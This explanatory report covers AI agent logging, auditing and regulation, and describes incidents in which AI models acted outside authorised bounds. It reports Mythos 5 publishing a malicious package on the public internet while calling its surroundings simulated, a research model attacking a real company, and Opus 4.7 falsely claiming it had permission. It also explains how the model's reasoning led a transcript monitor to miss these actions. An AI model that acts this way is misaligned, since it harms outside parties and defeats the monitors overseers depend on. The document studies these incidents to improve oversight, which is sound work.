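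Mythos 5's behavior was harder to explain. In the incident that Anthropic considers most serious, the model published a malicious software package on the public internet while repeatedly describing its surroundings as simulated. Investigators replayed the incident from the point just before the model committed to this plan. When they added signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without these signs. The model stopped using its original route only when told explicitly that the system was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

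Other tests suggested that the model's earlier actions had biased its judgement. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each tool output on its own, identified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised that the systems were real at about 1% of its actions. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the decision, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

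A replay can also show that a reassuring outcome was partly luck. An unreleased research model stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. When investigators replayed that moment and let the model take up to 10 actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. The original log was accurate, but it recorded only one possible outcome.

Replays have weaknesses too. In the longer ones, another Claude model had to simulate the responses of outside systems. They also began partway through an attack, so the model being tested may have just continued what it was already doing. Language models graded most of the results, and staff couldn't check them all. Anthropic trusts differences between conditions more than any single percentage. It also trusts replays less than the models' written reasoning and answers to questions, because researchers have less experience interpreting replays.

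A model's answers can still mislead. When asked whether it had permission, Opus 4.7 said yes 75% of the time, but it always conceded that it had none when asked who had granted permission and whether that permission covered a real company's system. A leading question can therefore produce an admission that reveals little about what the model considered at the time.

### What the investigations left open

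The investigations did not settle whether Mythos 5 knew it was attacking real targets. AISI called this uncertain in its August technical paper, which Willison quotes. In its reasoning, the model had described the environment as simulated for 234 actions. Anthropic translated the model's internal activity into text and found signs at 44 of those actions that the environment was real. It treats this as weak evidence because the translations can be wrong, and its researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

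Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt AISI's test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people were simulated. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. The people in these tests were simulated, so the model's conclusion was correct even when its reasons weren't. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating the behaviour as important evidence, because a model that attacks whenever it persuades itself that nothing is real will eventually be wrong about that.

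Deciding who was responsible required evidence from outside the transcripts. Another company had built the misconfigured exercises, but Anthropic ran its models in them without the usual safeguards. Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with training exercises that reward a model for respecting boundaries and one without. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it more usable, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these exercises showed less biased reasoning, but Anthropic still couldn't identify a single root cause.

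A customer harmed by one of these attacks could find the model's actions in the transcript, but the decision about its training appears only in the developer's records. Anthropic chose to disclose that decision.

### Stopping an action and reviewing it later

None of this analysis could undo the intrusions. AISI's agents were active from 25 to 28 July before staff discovered them, and Anthropic found its January incident about seven months after it happened. Only a live monitor could have blocked the actions, although reviewers working afterward have more time and can compare many runs.

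Anthropic tested what two of its existing systems would have done in the three incidents it studied in depth. Neither system was running at the time. One was a live check from its programming agent, Claude Code, that denies dangerous actions, and the other was a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards.

| Incident | Actions the live check would have denied | Result of the later review |
|---|---|---|
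| Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably missed, with about 1% of actions flagged |
| Research model | 7% | Caught, probably because the model had mentioned the harm |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Caught, with about 50% of actions flagged during the attack |

The live check would have mostly failed in the research model's case, as would the later review in Mythos 5's case. With both, Anthropic would have had a good chance of detecting all three cases.

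The later review missed Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the instructions, tool calls and results, without the reasoning, the share of actions it flagged rose to about 50%. For the research model, however, the warning was in the reasoning. A deployer could therefore review each run twice, with and without the agent's reasoning, and have a person examine any run where the verdicts differ.

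Live monitoring can interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic doesn't use the live check in cybersecurity tests because it would block so much of what the tests require. A blocked agent may also try another route, as Mythos 5 often did in a small number of replays. Anthropic has since built live monitors that reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but it designed them after other safeguards had failed, so the result doesn't show how they would handle a new kind of problem.

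Nian and colleagues explain more generally why checks at one stage can't replace checks at another. Before deployment, reviewers can inspect an agent's code but not what the agent will do. A live monitor can track actions as they happen, but only within the system it controls. After the fact, reviewers can combine records from several systems but can't recover evidence that nobody captured.

In the email example, a live monitor could hold any message the agent rewrote after a block and show the employee both drafts. It might still let through a phone number spelled out in words. A weekly review could search all sent emails for that pattern, find the other customers affected, and provide a new rule for the live monitor.

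## Who may see the record: privacy, secrecy and outside auditors

To settle the complaint about the disputed email, an auditor needs the text of both drafts, the customer records the agent read and the name of the employee who approved the message. A log that holds all of this contains a second copy of the data the email disclosed. It also shows how an employee did her job from minute to minute, and its prompts and tool outputs may reveal trade secrets.

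Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a limit on how a company may collect, keep or redact evidence, not as one of their five dimensions. A log could therefore pass all their thresholds even if the company had no right to keep it.

Each copy of a log gives attackers another target. METR (2026), which receives confidential evidence from AI companies, reported two attacks on its own systems that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up charges on it, probably to get free computing. In May, attackers probed its public-facing systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither attack reached anything sensitive, but the second shows that an auditor's copy needs as much protection as the original.

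### What data-protection law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, so it applies to what the email log records about the customers and the employee. Five of its rules matter most here.

| Rule | What it requires | Effect on the email log |
|---|---|---|
| Minimisation (Article 5) | Personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for their purpose | The company can log the records behind the email, but needs a reason to copy the whole customer file |
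| Storage limitation (Article 5) | A company may keep data that identify people only as long as the purpose requires | The company has to choose a retention period and justify it |
| Erasure (Article 17) | People can have their data deleted in certain cases, for example when the company no longer needs them | The company can refuse if it needs the entries for a legal claim or has a legal duty to keep them |
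| Restriction (Article 18) | People who need their data for a legal claim can have the company keep them, even if it no longer needs them | The customer whose phone number the email disclosed can ask the company not to delete the evidence |
| Access (Article 15) | People can get a copy of their data and ask who received them | The same customer can ask what the email revealed and to whom |

The last two rules give the injured person a way to obtain a record they would otherwise never see. Access is limited because a copy must not harm other people's rights, and the regulation's preamble lists trade secrets among the interests to protect. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a customer of the Finnish bank Pankki S, who had requested log data, was entitled to know when and why staff had looked at his data. He could learn which employees had done so only if he needed their names to exercise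 his rights, and the court would still have to consider the employees' rights.

The regulation doesn't set a retention period in days. A short period reduces the damage if logs are stolen, but some harms take a long time to appear. Chan and colleagues argue that logs may have to outlast the agent that produced them, since a user can start a new agent with the old one's memory and continue the same work. Anthropic found its January 2026 incident only because it still had transcripts from seven months earlier.

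Customers may also want providers to keep few or no logs. Chan and colleagues found in 2024 that cloud providers were offering business customers access to language models with no logging of inputs or outputs, though Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours. A company that bought such a service for its email agent would have to keep its own log or do without one.

One compromise is to keep different parts of the record for different lengths of time. The email company might keep hashes, times and tool names for several years but delete the text of emails after six months, unless someone has complained. It would still have to justify the longer period, because a time and a tool name can identify an employee. Laws specific to AI may also set a minimum retention period for some logs.

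### Redacting before or after storage

A deployer can remove sensitive details from an entry before storing it, which limits what both a thief and an investigator can learn from it. If the software replaced every phone number with the words "phone number", the log of the disputed email would show that the agent had disclosed a phone number, but not whose. A filter that searches only for digits would also miss a number spelled out in words and leave it in the log.

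The company could instead store the complete entry and redact the auditor's copy. This preserves the evidence, but the auditor can't check the redacted copy against the hash chain. The company could avoid this by hashing each field separately and computing the entry's hash from those hashes. It could then give the auditor only the hash of the customer records field, and the auditor could still check the rest.

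### Opening three entries in a thousand

Bindschaedler and colleagues chose the whole event as the unit of disclosure. Their Flight Recorder splits each event into a short record and a payload. The record contains an identifier, a sequence number, the time, the tool's name, and hashes of the previous record and the payload. The payload contains the sensitive content, such as the text of an email. The hash chain and the published roots cover only the records, so nobody has to reveal a payload to show that the log is intact.

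The recorder encrypts each payload with its own key. All the keys come from one master secret through HKDF, a standard function that turns a secret and a label into a new key. Someone who has the new key can't work backwards to the secret. The recorder first derives a key for each batch *t*, then a key for each event *i* in that batch:

*K*ₜ = HKDF(*master*, *batch identifier*)

*k*ₜ,ᵢ = HKDF(*K*ₜ, *event identifier*)

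Suppose a log has 1,000 events and an auditor needs three of them: the database query, the blocked draft and the sent email. The audit would go like this:

1. The company gives the auditor the short records, which show which tool the agent used and when.
2. The auditor picks three events and asks for their payloads.
3. The company supplies the three encrypted payloads and the three event keys.
4. The auditor decrypts each payload, hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the event's record.
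5. The auditor checks, with a Merkle proof, that each record belongs to a batch whose root the company had already published.

The other 997 payloads stay unreadable. The company can't easily steer the auditor towards harmless entries, because the records list every event in the log. An auditor who saw two uses of the email tool a few minutes apart would ask for both payloads.

The weakness is that anyone who obtains the batch key *K*ₜ can derive the key of every event in that batch, since the event identifiers are readable. If each batch holds 100 events and the three events fall in three different batches, a court order for the batch keys would expose 300 events instead of three. For an agent as slow as the email agent, one batch key could open a week of customers' correspondence. The master secret would open the entire log. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their scheme gives selective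 disclosure when the company cooperates with an audit, but doesn't protect against an order to disclose everything.

They suggest zero-knowledge proofs as a future improvement, which would let the company prove that an event took place and complied with a rule without revealing its content. Such a proof could establish that someone approved the email but couldn't settle the complaint, which depends on the email's text.

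The scheme also can't force a company to hand over keys or payloads. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the company must agree separately with its customers or regulator on where to store the payloads and when to disclose them. If an outside custodian held a copy of the keys, the company couldn't block an audit by withholding them, but the custodian would be another target for theft.

### Erasing an entry by destroying its key

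Deleting an event from a hash chain breaks the chain, which complicates erasure requests. If a company stores payloads separately from records, it can delete a payload and leave its record in place. Encrypted copies of the payload may remain in backups or with an auditor, but the company can make them all unreadable at once by destroying the only key.

The Flight Recorder's keys don't suit this purpose. If the company destroys one event's key, it can derive that key again from the batch key, and it can derive the batch key again from the master secret. To make a single entry permanently unreadable, the company would have to destroy the master secret and lose every other encrypted payload as well.

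A deployer that expects erasure requests could instead generate a random key for each event and store the keys in a separate table. At 32 bytes each, a million keys take 32 megabytes. Destroying one key then makes only that event's payload unreadable, and a court order for selected keys exposes only those events. But the deployer must also erase the key from any backup of the table, and an auditor who has already decrypted the payload still has the text.

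The hash left in the record can leak information too. Suppose the email followed a standard template and only the phone number varied. Someone who knew the template could insert every possible ten-digit number, hash each version and find the one that matched. Adding a long random value to the payload before hashing prevents this, as long as the value is encrypted with the payload and becomes unreadable when the payload does.

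The GDPR doesn't specify whether destroying an encryption key counts as erasing the data. The argument that it does relies on the regulation's test for anonymous information, which is whether anyone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. If the encryption is strong and no copy of the key survives, probably nobody could. The readable part of the record may still relate to an identifiable person, so the company has to consider it separately.

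Key destruction also gives a dishonest company an easy way to destroy evidence. It could delete the key to the blocked draft and claim that a customer had asked for erasure. The company should therefore log each destruction, with the reason and the person who authorised it, and suspend all destruction when a complaint arrives. Even an honest request can cause problems when an entry concerns several people. The disputed email contains one customer's order and another's phone number, so erasing it for one of them could remove evidence the other needs.

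### The power of whoever holds the logs

Encryption limits what an auditor sees, but the deployer still holds the master secret. The deployer could misuse the records, or a government could demand them. Chan and colleagues warn that agents' records can amount to surveillance of users. They add that agents may be easier to watch than people, because much of what agents do passes through a few deployers.

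One proposal would limit access to the record in two ways. The first is by level of detail, which can range from overall statistics to entries without names to fully identifiable entries. The second is by number of entries, from the whole log to the results of approved searches to particular entries that the requester has to justify. Each party would get the least it needs for a legitimate purpose. A regulator studying how often agents send wrong emails could work from statistics, while someone investigating a single email would need identifiable entries, perhaps with the approval of an independent adjudicator. Identifiable data is already collected in some high-volume activities. The US futures regulator, for example, collects personal information on traders above a certain size so that it can add up their positions across accounts and brokers.

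The risk grows if governments try to extend logging to people who run agents without a deployer. Chan and colleagues consider two ways to reach them. Cloud companies that rent out computing power could ask large customers to prove that they log and identify their agents. Online services could turn away agents that lack identifiers from trusted deployers. But a handful of companies dominate cloud computing, so watching their customers would come close to watching much of society. If useful services accepted only certified agents, people would have to use certified deployers, even ones that logged far too much or didn't support their language.

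Their alternatives would spread this power more widely:

- Data trusts would let users, or representatives who answer to them, decide who may use the records. Cloud companies' logs could go into similar decentralised custody.
- Open-source software would let people add identifiers to agents they run themselves, and independent bodies would certify the identifiers. The model is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites.
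- Only services with serious risks, such as laboratories that handle pathogens, would require identifiers.
- Courts could take good logging into account when deciding liability, which would encourage people to keep records without shutting out those who don't.

Chan and colleagues present these as options to explore, and each has limits. Voluntary standards won't reveal much about malicious users, who have no reason to adopt them. A data trust can keep a deployer from misusing logs only if the deployer doesn't keep its own copy, and most deployers need a copy to run and repair their agents. Trusts seem more practical for records that several companies contribute to, such as a shared archive of incidents.

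### How much outside evaluators can see

The same questions arise on a larger scale when outsiders examine the companies that build the most capable models. These companies hold millions of transcripts of their own agents' work, along with safety test results and training details that they consider trade secrets. Until recently, outsiders saw selected parts of this material. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, the non-public evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees.

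METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 report, shows why outsiders wanted to see more. Anthropic's models had reached the top of the scale on most of its autonomy tests, so its conclusion that the models couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. An outsider who reads only the result of such a survey can't tell what the staff had seen or how they interpreted the question.

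Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a different arrangement, in which evaluators work inside the company. They can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to employees directly. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment and a workspace. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations.

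| Evaluators | Access | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report |
| Anthropic's other evaluators, such as Accenture and SecureBio | Less than METR has | Greater, because these evaluators have more limited rights to publish |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Within a scope agreed with each | Can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

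These terms followed a dispute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. Proposed safeguards included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at once. METR now has agreements with both companies, so such a ban could apply only to individuals.

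### What redaction removes

Redaction causes the most trouble when the same fact is both a trade secret and evidence of risk. If a company's AI has greatly sped up its research, both competitors and people worried about the consequences would like to know how. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this subject with extensive access. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers.

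METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which is much better than having them hidden, but they still can't judge what the missing evidence means. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

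Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but shouldn't also have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. Published evidence lets scientists tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. It also shows companies what their competitors do about safety in enough detail to copy it, which they rarely learn privately. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. She worked on METR's report on the break-in at Hugging Face, which described its methods in an appendix but left out the prompts and code.

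Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. Its solution is for evaluators to see the private evidence and publish their reasoning and conclusions. This is similar to the auditor who opens three entries in a thousand, but hashes in the email log show that those entries are authentic and how many others remain closed. Readers of METR's reports have only METR's description of what the company redacted.

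### When more access changed the verdict

METR's reviews from autumn 2026 show that private evidence can change an evaluator's conclusions. On 20 October it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but examples withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

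The additional evidence changed METR's view of a safeguard but not the overall verdict. METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. Limited capability stops being a reason for confidence as models improve. METR also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

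METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November. METR had seen a private version of the report and other non-public data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models of mid-July might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A reader told only that METR agreed risk was low would have missed the more important finding in each review.

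### Audits that only reassure

An audit can do harm if people treat it as a check when it isn't one, and an accurate report may change nothing if nobody has to respond to it. In *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (2024), Birhane and colleagues surveyed audits by regulators, academics, journalists, consultants and others, and found that only some led to accountability. They argue that results depend on an audit's design and institutional setting as well as its technical quality.

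Gyges (2026) makes a similar case against embedded evaluation in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concluding that METR isn't a meaningful check because it has too few staff, isn't independent enough and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. Anthropic has compared METR's team to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

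Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluations, and that Anthropic itself considers pooled or government funding better. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. As long as each company chooses its evaluators, it can favour those that ask to see less.

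People who favour staged access reply that waiting for a perfectly independent auditor would leave outsiders with nothing in the meantime. They think reviewers with moderate access and a detailed company report can probably form a fairly accurate picture, as long as the company doesn't lie outright. Early reviews also give both sides practice. METR's access grew from documents and interviews in 2025 to a place inside the company a year later. Supporters concede that the process might not hold up when risks and commercial pressure are greater, and that a company could choose a biased reviewer.

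The evidence so far supports part of each argument. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's monitoring and risk report, so its reviews do more than reassure. But it can't make Anthropic fix the monitoring or delay a model. In Bovens's terms, METR can ask questions and pass judgement, but only regulators, courts, customers or the company itself can impose consequences. More access wouldn't give METR that power, but it would give the others better evidence to act on.

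The company with the email agent could adopt some of these terms when it hires an auditor. Its contract could let the auditor choose which log entries to open, publish without the company's approval and state when a redaction affected a finding. It could also bar the company from ending the audit early because of its findings. A company would lose little by accepting these terms if the log supported its account, so a customer could reasonably ask why a company had refused them.

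## What laws and standards require

The email company's auditor can open log entries only because the company agreed to it in a contract. For some agents, the European Union's AI Act requires companies to keep records and lets authorities fine those that don't. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its logging and documentation rules won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

The European Commission says in its FAQ that the EU AI Act does not treat agents as a separate category. An agent usually counts as an AI system that contains a general-purpose model, so the rules for both apply. The Act's logging duties cover only systems it classifies as high-risk.

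Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. The term "deployer" excludes people who use a system only for personal purposes.

### Which agents count as high-risk

An agent can be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, whose safety an outside body must assess. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for a use that the Act lists in one of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

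An agent that emails customers about delayed orders fits neither description, so the Act doesn't require anyone to log its actions. The same is true of most AI systems. When the Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that about 85% of them would face no requirements. The company using the agent may still have to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system, and data-protection law applies to whatever the company chooses to record.

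Suppose the company also has the agent read job applications, decide whom to reject and email the rejections. Selecting job applicants is one of the listed uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) addresses several arguments a company might make that such an agent isn't high-risk. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

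According to the European Commission, the EU AI Act's requirements still apply when an employee approves every rejection, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people, and adding an approval step is not enough to qualify.

The company might also divide the work among several agents, with one summarising applications, another scoring them and a third writing the emails. The guidelines treat these agents as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, and they include "agentic AI systems" in this rule. A part can be excluded only if it is genuinely separable and its output doesn't materially influence individual cases.

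The guidelines could have the widest effect on agents sold for general office work. If a provider presents its agent as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the agent counts as high-risk. Excluding a use such as sorting CVs in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's advertisements show the agent doing it.

If the provider has clearly excluded recruitment and the email company uses the agent for it anyway, the company can become the provider and take on all the provider's duties. The original provider normally has to help by supplying technical documents, known limitations and access for testing. However, it doesn't have to help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its agent into a high-risk system. The company would then have to document an agent it didn't build, without a right under this rule to the builder's records.

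### When the duties start

The duties for stand-alone systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July.

| High-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, with a use in one of the eight areas | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
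| Built into a regulated product | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission had proposed that the duties start once technical standards were available, or by a set date at the latest. The final text has fixed dates instead. According to its preamble, the duties were delayed because the standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities. The wording of the articles on logs and on instructions for deployers did not change.

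Systems already on the market get more time. If a provider starts selling a recruitment agent before 2 December 2027, the rules won't apply until the provider significantly changes the agent's design. The exemption also covers later buyers of the same type and model. Agents that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

This exemption is easier to apply to a machine than to an agent, whose prompt may change weekly. The preamble doesn't specify whether a new system prompt or underlying model would count as a significant design change. A provider that wants to keep the exemption has a reason to argue that neither counts.

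Other laws may replace some of the AI Act's duties for products. The Commission can limit the Act's logging and documentation rules where existing product law gives equal or better protection, and has until August 2027 to specify where. The 2026 regulation also exempted machinery almost entirely from direct application of the Act. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to machinery law, including one on keeping logs, and they should apply by 2 August 2028. If the care robot that failed to call for help counted as machinery, its manufacturer's duty to keep a log would come from machinery law.

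### What Article 12 requires an agent to log

The logging rule is short, as the full text in the European Commission's *Article 12* shows. A high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. It must be able to record events that are relevant for three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system might present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
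- helping the provider monitor the system after selling it
- helping the deployer monitor how the system operates.

"Risk" here means a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the definition of a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

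The article does not list the fields that most systems must log, so the provider has to work out what the three purposes require. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* advises providers to base this decision on their risk assessment and the system's intended purpose. The table applies the rule to the agent that rejects job applicants. The table's judgements are interpretations, since no court has ruled on them.

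| Part of the run | Does Article 12 require a record? |
|---|---|
| The decision to reject an applicant | Almost certainly, because a pattern of decisions could reveal discrimination |
| A draft that the policy check blocked | Probably, because it may be a sign of risk |
| A new model version, an edited prompt or a new memory note | Yes, if it could lead to a substantial modification |
| The full text of the application and the email | Left to the provider's judgement |
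| The employee who approved the rejection, and what the request showed | Left to the provider's judgement |
| The handover from the assistant to a sub-agent | Left to the provider's judgement |
| The model's reasoning | Left to the provider's judgement |
| Hashes, signatures or other protection against later edits | Not mentioned |

The third row matters more for agents than for older kinds of software. An agent that saves a note preferring applicants from certain universities has changed how it selects people, even though nobody released a new version. A log of only tool calls might show that the agent wrote to memory but not what it wrote, so it would probably not serve the article's first purpose.

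For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs to include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. It does not explicitly require other systems to log who approved a result, so a provider of a recruitment agent could leave approvers' names out of its log and argue that it had complied.

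Article 12 doesn't require logs to be tamper-evident either. A plain text file that the company's engineers can edit could satisfy it, although that would be the lowest of Nian and colleagues' four levels of integrity. The Act's cybersecurity requirements address attacks on the system by outsiders, so they might cover an intruder who alters the log, but they don't give an auditor a way to tell whether the company altered it.

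### Keeping the logs

Article 12 requires systems to be able to record logs, and Articles 19 and 26 require companies to keep them. Article 19, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially data-protection law, can change the period, and financial institutions keep the logs under their sector's rules.

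Six months may be too short for the people affected. If the company rejected an applicant on 10 January 2028 and she learned in August that others had complained of discrimination, the company might already have deleted the log entries. A regulator could decide that six months was too short for a recruitment agent, since such complaints often take longer to emerge. But the Act doesn't specify a period for recruitment, so the company wouldn't know in advance what the regulator would accept.

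Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control. If a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor may hold the logs of tool calls while the deployer holds the logs of sent emails, and each has to keep only its own. A firm that supplies a skill for looking up applicants is neither the provider nor the deployer of the agent, so Articles 19 and 26 don't require it to keep any logs.

The Act partly fills this gap by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its models, tools and components. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The provider could use it to require the skill's publisher to keep logs and hand them over after a complaint. But free and open-source tools are exempt, and many skills are free files that an agent downloads.

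Besides storing the logs, deployers must monitor the system, assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace, and rejected applicants are entitled to know that the employer used one on them.

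### Documents for regulators and deployers

Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. The documentation is intended for national authorities and the bodies that check compliance through conformity assessments. The article gives customers and rejected applicants no right to see it. The 2026 regulation lets small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones, use a simplified form that the Commission will publish.

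Under Article 13, deployers receive separate instructions for use. According to Mishcon de Reya, these must describe the human oversight measures, the maintenance the system needs (including software updates) and, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

This last item is the closest thing in the Act to the Auditability Card, but the card calls for developers to disclose what their logs can't show, such as the handover to a sub-agent. Under the Act, a provider could describe how to export and read its logs without mentioning that they don't record who approved an action. A deployer that needs to check whether its own approval rule was followed should ask about this before buying the agent.

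Providers of general-purpose models have to give information to companies that build on their models, whatever the risk class of the resulting system. Even a company whose agent only emails customers can therefore get some documentation. This documentation covers the model but not the scaffold, the tools or the records of individual runs.

### Who enforces the rules

Most high-risk systems in the eight areas are released without an outside assessment. Among the stand-alone systems, only biometric ones currently involve an assessment body, so the provider of a recruitment agent judges for itself whether its logging is adequate. An authority might not examine that judgement until something has gone wrong.

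National authorities supervise most companies. The Commission's AI Office supervises many agents whose model and system come from the same company or corporate group. It would probably supervise an agent that OpenAI or Anthropic built on its own model, while a national authority would supervise a company that built a recruitment agent on another company's model.

The 2026 regulation gives the AI Office several of the powers that METR lacks. The office can order a company to provide access to its system and explain it, inspect the company's premises, appoint independent auditors, and require the company to preserve data. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate.

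The AI Office has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, but a company may be free to delete the relevant log after six months. The office's power to order the company to keep the log could therefore be important. If the office learns of a problem too late to issue that order, it may lack the evidence to fine the company.

Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a guide to the amended text, lists maximum fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking most of the duties on providers and deployers, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information. Someone who handed over a falsified log would risk the second fine, but only if the authority had another record to compare it with.

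People affected by a high-risk system can complain to an authority and obtain an explanation of a decision about them. The rejected applicant could learn the main reasons for the decision this way, but she would have to rely on data-protection law, a court or the authority to obtain the log entries behind it.

### Standards that are meant to fill the gaps

European product laws usually set goals and leave the technical details to standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has recognised in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the legal requirement the standard covers. It can choose another method, but then has to show that it is adequate.

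ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for AI system logging, and the appliedAI Institute expects its European version to give concrete guidance on recording events. The European draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Because it is a draft, following it gives a company no presumption of legal compliance.

Late standards were one of the main reasons for postponing the duties. The preamble to the 2026 regulation states that the delay in standards made compliance more burdensome than expected, because companies had to prepare without knowing what would satisfy the rules. The regulation also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of deployers, including Articles 12 and 26.

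A standard could settle most of the rows that the table leaves to the provider's judgement. It could require an agent's log to identify approvers, include blocked actions, link each sub-agent's work to the original request and use a hash chain. If it only required providers to document which events they choose to log, the rejected applicant would be in much the same position as now.

Engineers have proposed more detailed formats at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Sharif's Agent Audit Trail is one, and another draft proposes an architecture for auditing agents. Both are individual drafts, which anyone can submit and which expire after six months unless renewed. Neither is an IETF standard, and following either has no legal effect under the AI Act.

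Other guidance is voluntary. The May 2026 Singapore Consensus goes further than Article 12 by recommending that agents' reasoning be recorded. US companies can choose whether to use NIST's risk management framework. A customer can make either document binding by writing it into a contract, but that does not protect third parties, such as a person whose phone number ends up in someone else's email.

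### Should the law require logs?

The main argument for compulsory logging is that a company has little reason to collect evidence against itself. Job applicants, unlike customers with enough bargaining power, can't insist on good logs, and no later investigation can recover a blocked draft that nobody recorded. The frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined lacked independently checkable records, which suggests that the market hasn't solved the problem so far.

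Critics object to the cost. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 each for certain high-risk systems. A small company with three such agents could pay around €70,000 to €120,000 if it couldn't share any of the work between them.

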